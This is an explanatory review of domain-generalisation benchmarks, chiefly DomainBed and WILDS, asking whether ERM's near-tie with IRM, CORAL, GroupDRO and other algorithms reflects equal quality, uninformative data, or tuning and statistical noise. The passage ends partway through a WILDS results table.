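# Domain-generalisation benchmarks and whether they can tell algorithms apart

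## Domain generalisation, empirical risk minimisation and what a tie could mean

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it also works on a source that was not in its training data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) reviewed about a hundred articles from a decade of research, covering more than thirty algorithms. They also built DomainBed, a common test for such algorithms, and found none that clearly beat ordinary training, which takes no special measures to handle new sources. This near-tie could be due to the algorithms themselves, the data in the test, or the way researchers tune and score the models.

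### A classifier that moves to a new hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not in its training data.

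Part of the explanation is that pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images showed it, than at NIH, where 1.2% did. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. A network could do this, because a second network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital system from the X-ray was right more than 99.9% of the time for both NIH and Mount Sinai. Recognising the hospital system doesn't help in Indiana, where every patient comes from the same one. To test the explanation, the researchers assembled artificial training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in pneumonia rates. With 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did on images from the two training hospitals. With 9% at one and 1% at the other, its score on the training hospitals' images rose,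 but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

Pooling may still have helped, despite the drop between hospitals. The network trained on both systems scored higher in Indiana than the networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), although Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. The problem can also occur when hospitals differ less than these do. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems, and the drop also appeared when the training images all came from a single region.

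### Domains, shortcuts and stable features

A domain is a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of data from real applications, writes $P_d$ for the distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in domain $d$. In domain generalisation, none of the test domains is used for training. The benchmark's Camelyon17 dataset consists of small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to predict whether a patch contains tumour. In-distribution accuracy is measured on new patches from the training hospitals, and out-of-distribution accuracy is measured on patches from a hospital not used in training.

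Koh and colleagues distinguish domain generalisation from subpopulation shift, in which every test domain also occurs in training but in different proportions, and the usual goal is to perform well on the worst-scoring domain. The distinction is not sharp, because a domain may be present in training but very rare. Some algorithms address both problems.

Domain adaptation is a different and easier problem, because the algorithm sees unlabelled data from the test domain during training. For Camelyon17, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) supplies 600,030 unlabelled patches from the test hospital. The paper's rationale is that hospitals accumulate such images in normal operation, while labelling them takes a pathologist's time. An algorithm can learn from these patches what the new hospital's stain looks like. In domain generalisation, the algorithm gets no data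 from the test hospital, labelled or unlabelled. A company faces this problem when it ships a diagnostic tool before it knows who will buy it.

With no data from the new domain, an algorithm has to assume that something stays the same. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate this with pictures of cows and camels. Most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so a network can do well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. The green background is a shortcut (also called a spurious feature), which predicts the label in the training domains but has a different relation to it elsewhere. The animal's shape is a stable feature, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain considered. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in another's. That difference is evidence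 that grass is not a defining feature of cows, and it is lost if the two collections are shuffled together.

Arjovsky and colleagues also give a numerical case small enough to solve by hand. A quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, the thing to predict, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y \leftarrow X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

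There are two training domains, one with $\sigma^2=10$ and one with $\sigma^2=20$. The best linear prediction from $X_1$ alone is $\hat Y=X_1$ in both, so $X_1$ is stable. The best linear prediction from both quantities is

$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2,$$

which depends on the domain and rests almost wholly on $X_2$. If the two domains contribute equal amounts of data, least squares on the pool gives $X_2$ a weight of 15/16. The mean squared error is then about 0.94, against 15 for the predictor that uses $X_1$ only. Average training error therefore favours the shortcut by a factor of sixteen. The warning sign, meanwhile, is faint: for a predictor that uses $X_2$ alone, the best coefficient moves only from 0.95 to 0.98 between the two domains. Now let a new domain fix $X_2$ at a million whatever $Y$ is. The pooled predictor becomes useless and the predictor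 $\hat Y=X_1$ does not notice.

### Ordinary training and three rivals

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the textbook name for ordinary training: pool the training domains and minimise the average error on them. A loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a single prediction is. For $n$ domains with $m$ examples each, the notation of Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, comes down to

$$R_d(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f(x_i^d),y_i^d\big),\qquad f_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}R_d(f).$$

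Here $R_d(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ in domain $d$. ERM ignores the domain labels, so assigning every X-ray to a random hospital would not change the minimum. The three competing methods below all use the labels, and each is based on a different assumption about what a new domain will share with the old ones.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, rests on the idea that if a feature relates to the label in the same way everywhere, one and the same classifier on top of it should be the best possible in every domain at once. In its pure form IRM searches for an internal representation of the input that has this property. That means solving one optimisation problem inside another, so the researchers replaced it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

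$$\min_f\ \sum_d R_d(f)+\lambda\sum_d\Big\|\nabla_{w}\,R_d(w\cdot f)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2 .$$

The $w$ in the penalty is a single number that multiplies the model's output. If a slightly larger or smaller multiplier would lower the loss in some domain, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty rises. In the numerical case, the gradient for $\hat Y=X_1$ is zero in both training domains. The pooled predictor's loss would fall if its output were scaled down where $\sigma^2=10$ and up where $\sigma^2=20$, so both domains add to its penalty. $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts against the average loss, and at $\lambda=0$ the objective is just ERM.

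CORAL, short for correlation alignment, began as a method for domain adaptation. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, took labelled images from one domain and unlabelled images from another, and penalised the difference between the covariances of the network's features in the two. The version for domain generalisation compares the training domains with each other and, as *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* notes of DomainBed's code, adds the feature means. Up to scaling constants it is

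$$\min_f\ \sum_d R_d(f)+\lambda\sum_{d<d'}\Big(\|\mu_d-\mu_{d'}\|^2+\|C_d-C_{d'}\|_F^2\Big),$$

where $\mu_d$ and $C_d$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the features in domain $d$, and the last term adds up the squared differences between matrix entries. The motivation is that a classifier will travel better if the features it receives look statistically alike whichever domain they come from. The penalty cannot stand alone, as Sun and Saenko point out, because a network could satisfy it perfectly by mapping every image to the same point.

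Arjovsky and colleagues object that matching can enforce the wrong kind of sameness. In their numerical example, the stable feature $X_1$ has a variance of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so a penalty on differing distributions would discourage the model from using the feature it should rely on. How much this matters depends on the data. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that stain is the main difference between hospitals in tissue collections like Camelyon17, and the patches are balanced between tumour and normal tissue, so matching looks sensible there. It looks less suitable for Mount Sinai and NIH, because their pneumonia rates are very different and the features of sick lungs should therefore be more common at one than at the other.

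GroupDRO, for group distributionally robust optimisation, starts from the observation that a good average can conceal a group of examples on which the model fails, and so minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ R_g(f).$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, formed their groups $g$ by combining the label with whether a known shortcut was present. For example, when the task is to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, words such as "never" are a shortcut to the answer "contradiction", and one group contains the contradictions without such words. DomainBed uses the domains themselves as groups. During training, a group with a high loss gets more weight in the next steps.

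Whether minimising the worst-group loss discourages a shortcut depends on how the groups are chosen. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, a solution of the worst-domain problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the domain losses. If the shortcut lowers the loss in every training domain, as $X_2$ does, no weighting of those domains will discourage its use. Groups defined by combinations of label and shortcut include one where the shortcut misleads, and weight on that group does discourage its use. Sagawa and colleagues found a second problem in practice. A large network can fit its training data perfectly, and a model with zero loss on every example is optimal for both ERM and GroupDRO. To get different results from the two methods, they had to prevent a perfect fit by strongly penalising large weights or stopping the training early.

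### Hiding one domain at a time

To test generalisation to an unseen domain, researchers usually train an algorithm on all but one of a dataset's domains and measure its accuracy on the one left out. They repeat this for each domain and average the results to get the algorithm's score. PACS, one of the datasets in DomainBed, has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four domains: art, cartoons, photos and sketches. In one round, the algorithm trains on cartoons, photos and sketches and is tested on art. A benchmark usually then averages these scores across datasets.

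Two features of this procedure affect how to interpret a tie. First, results are averaged across domains, so an algorithm that does better than ERM on sketches but worse on photos can tie with it overall. Second, the experimenter must choose the learning rate, the length of training and the constant $\lambda$ before testing on the hidden domain. This choice, called model selection, needs validation data, which can only come from the training domains if the hidden domain is to remain unseen.

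### Three readings of a tie

If ERM and a rival finish within a point of each other, the simplest interpretation is that the algorithms are equally good and the extra terms in the rival's objective don't help. Li and colleagues give a theoretical argument for something close to this. They prove that a model's expected error in unseen domains is at most its training error plus terms that grow with the complexity of the model class and shrink as the number of domains and examples increases. From this they conjecture that the many published algorithms differ mainly in how tightly they control complexity, which a well-regularised ERM can do as well. But the bound assumes that training and test domains are drawn at random from one population, and it applies to the average over that population. It is much less informative about a single hospital where a shortcut's correlation with the label has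 reversed. A tie would therefore be good evidence of equality if it persisted, after generous tuning of both algorithms, on data where ordinary training is known to learn a harmful shortcut. A clear win for the rival on such data would be evidence against equality.

A tie may also occur because the test data don't expose the difference between the algorithms. IRM differs from ERM in how it treats shortcuts, but relying on a shortcut doesn't hurt ERM if the shortcut still works in the hidden domain. Suppose we add a third domain to the numerical example, with $\sigma^2=30$ and everything else unchanged. This domain is well outside the range of the training domains, yet the pooled predictor has a mean squared error of about 1 there, while the stable predictor $\hat Y=X_1$ has an error of 30. A benchmark built from such domains would rank ERM far ahead of a method that had found the stable predictor.

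A dataset can also produce a tie by being too hard for every algorithm. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why a network that has seen only realistic photographs should be able to classify cartoons at all. If the training domains do not contain the information needed, every algorithm will fall short by a similar amount. To test whether the data explain a tie, one can check whether models that rely on a shortcut lose accuracy in the hidden domain, or build a dataset in which the shortcut reverses and see whether scores that were close elsewhere now differ.

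Finally, tuning and noise may hide a real difference. Most of the rivals have settings under which they behave like ERM, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out. The shortcut still works on validation images from the training hospitals, so a researcher who picks $\lambda$ by accuracy on those images will tend to pick a small one, and the model tested on the hidden hospital will then behave much like ERM. Li and colleagues argue that accuracy on new examples from familiar domains overestimates performance elsewhere, and they would rather validate on whole domains held back from training. In an earlier version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) worried that one method may beat another only because its random search for settings got lucky. Such luck can just as easily hide a real difference if it favours the weaker method.

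More repetitions, with new random choices each time, show how large a difference the test could have detected. Oracle selection, which chooses the settings using labelled data from the test domain, is a more direct way to check whether tuning explains a tie. Its use of test labels makes it unfair for ranking algorithms, but it is useful as a diagnostic. If an algorithm beats ERM only under oracle selection, it can produce a better model, but the ordinary selection procedure failed to find it.

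Oracle selection alone, however, cannot show whether a tie means the algorithms are equally good. If the shortcut still predicts the label in the hidden domain, even a researcher who uses that domain's labels to choose settings would pick the one closest to ERM, and the resulting tie would look the same as one between equally good algorithms. A dataset that reverses the shortcut has the opposite weakness, because validation data from the training domains can favour settings that rely on the shortcut, whichever algorithm is used.

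## DomainBed: no algorithm clearly beats the baseline

Before DomainBed, researchers usually tested each new algorithm in their own experiment, with different datasets, networks and data splits. Some papers left out how they had set the hyperparameters, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could not rule out that test data had influenced the choice. Scores from such experiments are hard to compare. Representation self-challenging (RSC), an algorithm that keeps switching off the features a network relies on most, had a published average of 87.8% on PACS. In DomainBed it reached 85.2%, and ERM reached 85.5%. RSC's score fell by 2.6 points between the two experiments, whereas no algorithm in DomainBed beats ERM by more than 0.8 points on PACS under ordinary tuning.

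### Seven datasets and 58,000 models

The conference version of the study (2021) compares ERM with thirteen other algorithms on seven image datasets. The first version (2020) included only eight others. Its scores come from an earlier round of experiments, so they provide a rough check on which differences between algorithms repeat.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 relations between a digit's colour and its label | 70,000 | 2 |
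| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | 4 older photo collections | 10,729 | 5 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photos | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 locations of wildlife cameras | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles, from photos to quick drawings | 586,575 | 345 |

The researchers trained a small network on the two MNIST datasets, which consist of handwritten digits. For the other five datasets, every algorithm started from the same ResNet-50, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, and adjusted the whole network. The training images also went through the same kinds of random changes for every algorithm: cropping, mirroring, colour shifts and occasional conversion to grey.

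For each algorithm and each hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and trained a model with each. They searched afresh each time, even for settings that all algorithms share, such as the learning rate. They repeated the study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, training 58,000 models in total. Every score is the mean of the three repeats, followed by its standard error, which estimates how much the mean would typically vary across reruns of the study. Many earlier papers repeated only the final training run, so their error bars left out variation from the hyperparameter search.

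To check whether 20 hyperparameter combinations were too few, the researchers tried 100 for ERM on PACS. With validation on the training domains, ERM scored 85.2, compared with 85.5 from 20 combinations. With oracle selection, its score rose from 86.7 to 88.0. The larger search therefore found better models, but selecting models by validation on the training domains missed them.

### Three rules for choosing a model

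DomainBed chooses among the 20 models in three ways. One is training-domain validation. If sketches are the hidden domain of PACS, this method sets aside a fifth of the art, cartoon and photo images and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that sketches are similar enough to the other three domains for the same model to do best on both.

Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real task. For each combination of hyperparameters, the researchers train three extra models, each on two of the three available domains, and test each one on the domain held out. They then use the combination with the best average score to train the final model on all three domains. This assumes that art, cartoons, photos and sketches are all draws from one population of domains, so that success on a held-out cartoon domain predicts success on sketches. A practical drawback is that the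 extra models train on one domain fewer than the final model. In a dataset with only three domains, they train on a single domain, so a method like CORAL has no second domain to match it with.

Oracle selection chooses the model using a fifth of the sketches, with their labels, and the final score comes from the other four fifths. It needs no assumption about how sketches relate to the other domains. To limit the advantage of using test-domain labels, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered only the final checkpoint (the saved state of the network) of each run, so the labels could not be used to decide when to stop training. The scores can be too high because selection uses the test domain, or too low because there are fewer checkpoints to choose from.

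Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete, and that every such rule is an assumption about the test domain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that some assumption is unavoidable. If two checkpoints disagree about an image, one possible new domain consists of only that image with the first checkpoint's predicted label, and another consists of the same image with the second checkpoint's label. A rule that uses only training domains must choose the same checkpoint for both, so it can't always be right. These domains are contrived, and the proof doesn't exclude rules that work well on the domains people meet in practice.

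Leave-one-domain-out validation has so far not proved better than training-domain validation. In DomainBed it did worse on average for every algorithm, although much of ERM's loss comes from Colored MNIST. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tests a rule that combines the two methods. The rule keeps the 16 best of 64 settings by training-domain validation, then chooses the one that does well and evenly on left-out domains. Zaveri designed the rule on VLCS and Office-Home and fixed it before using Terra Incognita and SVIRO, a set of car-interior images. Over the 14 hidden domains in the latter two datasets, the rule changed accuracy by +0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0, and it did worse than plain training-domain validation on nine of the 14. These results give no reason to expect a useful gain, although, as Zaveri acknowledges, the interval does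 not rule one out.

### The averages and the one-point claim

The table gives the average accuracy over all seven datasets for ERM and six other algorithms, three of which have not been described yet. SagNet trains a network to use the content of an image while randomising its style. Mixup trains on blends of two images from different domains. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) matches feature distributions across domains as CORAL does, but compares more than their means and covariances.

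| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| SagNet | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| GroupDRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compare their ERM with published results on four of the datasets. Their ERM averaged 81.9, while taking the best published rival on each dataset gives an average of 81.6. They attribute ERM's lead partly to their larger backbone, and they stress that the result does not refute the earlier work, since the rivals might also improve with a stronger implementation. The comparison under equal conditions is therefore more informative.

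Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's main claim is that no algorithm improves on ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. One column of their table contradicts this. With leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL scores 65.0 and ERM 63.2, a lead of 1.8 points. The claim was correct in the first version of the study, where CORAL scored 63.9 and ERM 63.8 under that rule, and no algorithm led ERM by more than 0.9.

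The exception, CORAL's 1.8-point lead, is weaker evidence than it looks. About a third of the lead comes from one of the 31 hidden domains, a camera location in Terra Incognita called L100, where CORAL scored 52.4 ± 7.2 and ERM 34.4 ± 5.6. In the first version, ERM scored 47.5 there. With standard errors this large, an 18-point gap at one camera could well be luck. No algorithm clearly beats ERM under training-domain validation, where CORAL leads by 0.9 points, or under oracle selection, where it leads by 0.5.

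The oracle column also helps to explain the tie. Knowing the test labels raised ERM's average by 2.1 points, and almost half of that came from Terra Incognita, where ERM went from 46.1 to 53.0. No rival gained nearly as much on that dataset by changing the algorithm: the best of them under ordinary validation, SagNet, reached 48.6. Better selection would thus have been worth more there than any of the thirteen alternative algorithms. But it would have helped the rivals too. CORAL rose from 47.6 to 52.8 on the same dataset, slightly below ERM. On the five datasets of natural images and drawings, then, poor selection costs everyone accuracy without hiding a large advantage of the rivals. (Colored MNIST is different, and IRM gains a lot from the oracle there.)

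### What three repeats can detect

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no improvement over ERM is statistically significant at the 5% level. How much this means depends on how large an improvement three repeats could have revealed. The calculations that follow use the published means and standard errors and do not appear in the paper. For two algorithms with mean scores $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ and standard errors $s_a$ and $s_b$, the t-test divides the gap by its own standard error:

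$$t=\frac{\bar a-\bar b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}.$$

With three repeats of each algorithm, a t-test between two algorithms has only 4 degrees of freedom, so the threshold for significance is $t = 2.78$, compared with about 2 when there are many repeats. If both standard errors are 0.5, which is typical of the table, the gap between the two algorithms has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$ and must reach $2.78\times 0.71\approx 2$ points to be significant. An algorithm that is truly 2 points better would reach significance only about half of the time. It would need to be about 2.7 points better to do so four times out of five.

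The threshold varies a lot between datasets. The next table applies the formula to CORAL and ERM under training-domain validation.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | CORAL's lead | Lead needed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.8 ± 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 86.2 ± 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.6 ± 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
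| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 41.5 ± 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

On Terra Incognita, the test would usually miss even a five-point advantage for CORAL over ERM. The PACS result is compatible with CORAL being anywhere from 0.3 points worse to 1.7 points better than ERM, so it does not establish that the two are equally good. The DomainNet comparison is far more precise, though its threshold for detecting a difference is approximate because the standard errors are rounded to 0.1.

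On Office-Home, CORAL's lead over ERM gives a $t$ of about 5. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred comparisons. But thirteen rivals and seven datasets make 91 comparisons with ERM under this selection rule, so we would expect 0.6 gaps of this size even if all the algorithms were equally good. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level among the 91 comparisons, raises the required $t$ to about 10. On Office-Home that means a lead of 4.2 points, well above CORAL's.

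The correction is strict, and CORAL probably does have a small advantage on Office-Home, perhaps one or two points. It was ahead of ERM in both versions of the study and under all three selection rules. In the first version, CORAL scored 68.6 and ERM 67.5, so half of CORAL's lead in the later version is due to a lower score for ERM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give no standard errors for the overall average either. Averaging over seven datasets reduces the noise somewhat. If the errors on different datasets are independent, CORAL's lead of 0.9 points has a standard error of about 0.3, and $t$ is about 2.8, very close to the threshold. This calculation makes no allowance for CORAL being the best of thirteen. In the first version, its lead was only 0.2. The data are compatible with a real advantage of half a point or with none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend either ERM, as the safe choice,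 or CORAL, because it has the highest average.

More repeats would settle such questions, but they require a lot of computation. With the same amount of noise, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap on a single dataset requires about thirteen repeats. Doing that for the whole of DomainBed would mean training some 250,000 models. Other areas of machine learning have the same problem. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes two reinforcement-learning algorithms whose difference was not significant with five runs each but was clear with ten. For AI agents, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point improvement with 80% probability takes nine runs per agent.

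### Gains and collapses inside an average

Several algorithms do clearly worse than ERM on DomainNet. ERM scores 40.9, GroupDRO 33.3, and DANN 38.3. (DANN, the domain-adversarial neural network, trains its features so that a second network cannot predict which domain an image came from.) Their standard errors are 0.2 or less, so these gaps would remain significant after the correction for 91 comparisons. DomainBed can therefore tell some algorithms apart, at least on its largest dataset, where the clear differences mostly favour ERM.

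GroupDRO may trail ERM on DomainNet because it spends much of its training on infographics and learns less about everything else. Infographics are one of the hard domains, so GroupDRO is likely to give them extra weight. It comes within 1.3 points of ERM when infographics are the hidden domain, and so absent from training, but falls 10.9 points behind when clip art is hidden. However, ERM scores only 18.8 on hidden infographics, which also leaves less room for a gap.

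An average over datasets hides such patterns. Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM), which gives the classifier a learned summary of the current domain, beats ERM by 4.7 points on Colored MNIST and loses to it by 5.4 on DomainNet, yet its overall average of 66.1 is only half a point below ERM's. Rotated MNIST also narrows the gaps between averages, because all fourteen algorithms score between 97.6 and 98.2 on it. Each dataset has one seventh of the weight, so even CORAL's 2.2-point gain on Office-Home adds only 0.3 to its average.

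The opposite happened to MMD, whose average of 63.3 makes it look like the worst algorithm in the study. Most of its deficit comes from a DomainNet score of 23.4 ± 9.5. With only three repeats, a standard error that large means the repeats differed enormously. Two near 33% and one near 4%, for example, would give almost exactly these figures. In the first version, MMD scored 39.4 ± 0.8 on the same dataset, which would raise its average to 65.6, ahead of GroupDRO and IRM. Oracle selection did not help (23.5 ± 9.4), so the bad repeat apparently produced no good model to choose. Occasional collapse makes a method a worse choice in practice, but it is a different fault from being three points less accurate everywhere.

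Some later researchers have tried not to rely on the average alone. *DGSAM* (2025) reports the standard deviation across test domains alongside each DomainBed score, to show whether an algorithm does well on all domains or only some. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports the usual DomainBed averages for comparison but warns that they can mislead.

### How a rival can turn into ERM

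Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute much of the tie to hyperparameter settings that make other algorithms behave like ERM. CORAL and IRM do so when their penalty weight is close to zero, and Mixup does so when each blend consists almost entirely of one image. An algorithm with such a setting should never do much worse than ERM, provided that the hyperparameter search finds the setting and validation selects it.

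How easily the search finds a setting where an algorithm behaves like ERM depends on the ranges. For IRM, the researchers drew the penalty weight $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale, so it is never zero and falls below 1 in only one draw in six. Among 20 draws, there is a 97% chance of at least one value below 1, but on average there are only about three. Each of these also comes with a random learning rate, batch size and other settings, which may be poor. IRM therefore has roughly three attempts at behaving like a well-tuned ERM, while ERM itself has 20. On DomainNet, IRM scored 33.9, seven points below ERM, which shows that the search does not always find a setting that matches ERM.

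This makes a tied score harder to interpret. On VLCS, for example, IRM scored 78.5 ± 0.5 and ERM 77.5 ± 0.4, a difference too small to establish with three repeats. IRM may have reached its score with a strong penalty that changed what the network learned, or with a weak one that changed almost nothing. Only the first case would be evidence about invariance as a training principle. The published tables list accuracies but not the selected penalty weights $\lambda$, so readers cannot tell from them which case occurred. Reporting $\lambda$ next to each score would be an easy improvement.

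### The benchmark since 2021

Researchers still use DomainBed's protocol. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), for instance, evaluates a new optimiser on the five non-digit datasets, with training-domain validation and three repeats. The code has since grown to include 32 algorithms and 11 datasets, according to the software's description, Facebook Research's *Welcome to DomainBed* (2020), but the full results linked there still date from October 2020. Eighteen of the listed algorithms therefore have no score from the common experiment.

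Inventors of domain-generalisation algorithms have published their own scores, and the test conditions have begun to differ again. One problem is the reuse of old baselines. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM's results for the four cameras of Terra Incognita match the first version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study in every mean and standard error. Copying old results saves computing time, but it compares new runs with runs from six years earlier, so changes in software and tuning since then may affect the comparison. ERM's average on Terra Incognita fell by 1.1 points between the two versions of the original study alone.

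A second difference is the selection rule. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports its main DomainBed results with oracle selection, which uses labels from the test domain. The comparison is fair if ERM is also tuned this way, but it doesn't show whether anyone could find the better settings without those labels.

The strength of the baseline also matters. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) beats ERM by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on Office-Home when the backbone is frozen and only the layers on top of it are trained. In that setting ERM averages 62.2 on PACS, over 20 points below its score in DomainBed, although a smaller backbone may account for part of the gap. When the whole network was trained, the new method scored 95.0 on the photos of PACS and ERM scored 95.1. This test covers only one held-out domain,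 the easiest in PACS, with three repeats, so it does not prove that the gains vanish in general, but it does show why a lead over a restricted ERM is weak evidence about the comparison in DomainBed.

### The limits Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz set

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that nobody can prove that an algorithm does not outperform ERM in general, because such a claim does not specify an experimental setting. They show only that many algorithms do not substantially improve on ERM with the datasets, backbone and tuning they used, and they leave the reader to judge how relevant that setting is.

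"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" also questions whether the scores can show how good domain generalisation could become. If ERM and its rivals all reach about 46% on Terra Incognita, this may be close to the best possible without data from the new camera, or all of them may be equally poor. The oracle results partly answer this, since ERM reached 53.0% with better settings. For most of the datasets, however, the highest achievable accuracy is unknown and can only be guessed from accuracy on new images from the training domains.

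They also caution that the algorithms rely on assumptions that can't be tested in advance for an unseen domain. Even ERM assumes that new data will follow the same distribution as the training data. The best algorithm should therefore depend on the problem, and an average over seven problems is a poor guide for someone with good reason to believe that one of the assumptions holds for theirs.

Finally, the DomainBed paper questions whether these are the right datasets. Someone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few, so a benchmark that forbids this tests a problem few people have. The paper suggests medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more realistic tests.

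## The comparison repeated on field data, video, audio and motion sensors

WILDS, the benchmark that includes the Camelyon17 tissue patches, appeared in December 2020 and uses data from working applications instead of cartoons and sketches. Koh and colleagues chose its ten datasets with specialists in each field. Each dataset had to have a shift that occurs in practice, a large loss of accuracy under ordinary training, and training data from several labelled domains, so that an algorithm has something to learn from. If the near-tie between algorithms in DomainBed came from its odd mixture of pictures, it should disappear on WILDS.

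### WILDS: cameras, hospitals, molecules and code

A model can score badly in a new domain simply because that domain is harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded wheat heads are hard to pick out whatever the model was trained on. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the domain shift, Koh and colleagues trained a second ERM model on a mixture of training and test domains wherever they had enough data, and scored both models on the test domains. On the wheat photographs, the second model scored 63.3 and the first 49.6. One network can therefore handle both sets of regions, but this does not show that any algorithm could find it without images from the new ones. Koh and colleagues left a dataset of police stops in New York out of the benchmark. Models did much worse on some groups in that dataset, but training on those groups did not help, so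 the shift was not the cause.

The table compares ERM's test-domain scores with those of three other algorithms. The units differ between rows, but higher is always better.

| Dataset and task | Domains | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species in photos | 323 cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17: tumour in tissue | 5 hospitals | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
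| RxRx1: genetic change in cell images | 51 batches | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: activity of molecules | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in photos | 47 places and times | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | 16 demographic groups | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW: land use from satellites | 16 years × 5 regions | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
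| PovertyMap: wealth from satellites | 23 countries, urban or rural | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon: sentiment of reviews | 2,586 reviewers | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150: code completion | 8,421 repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

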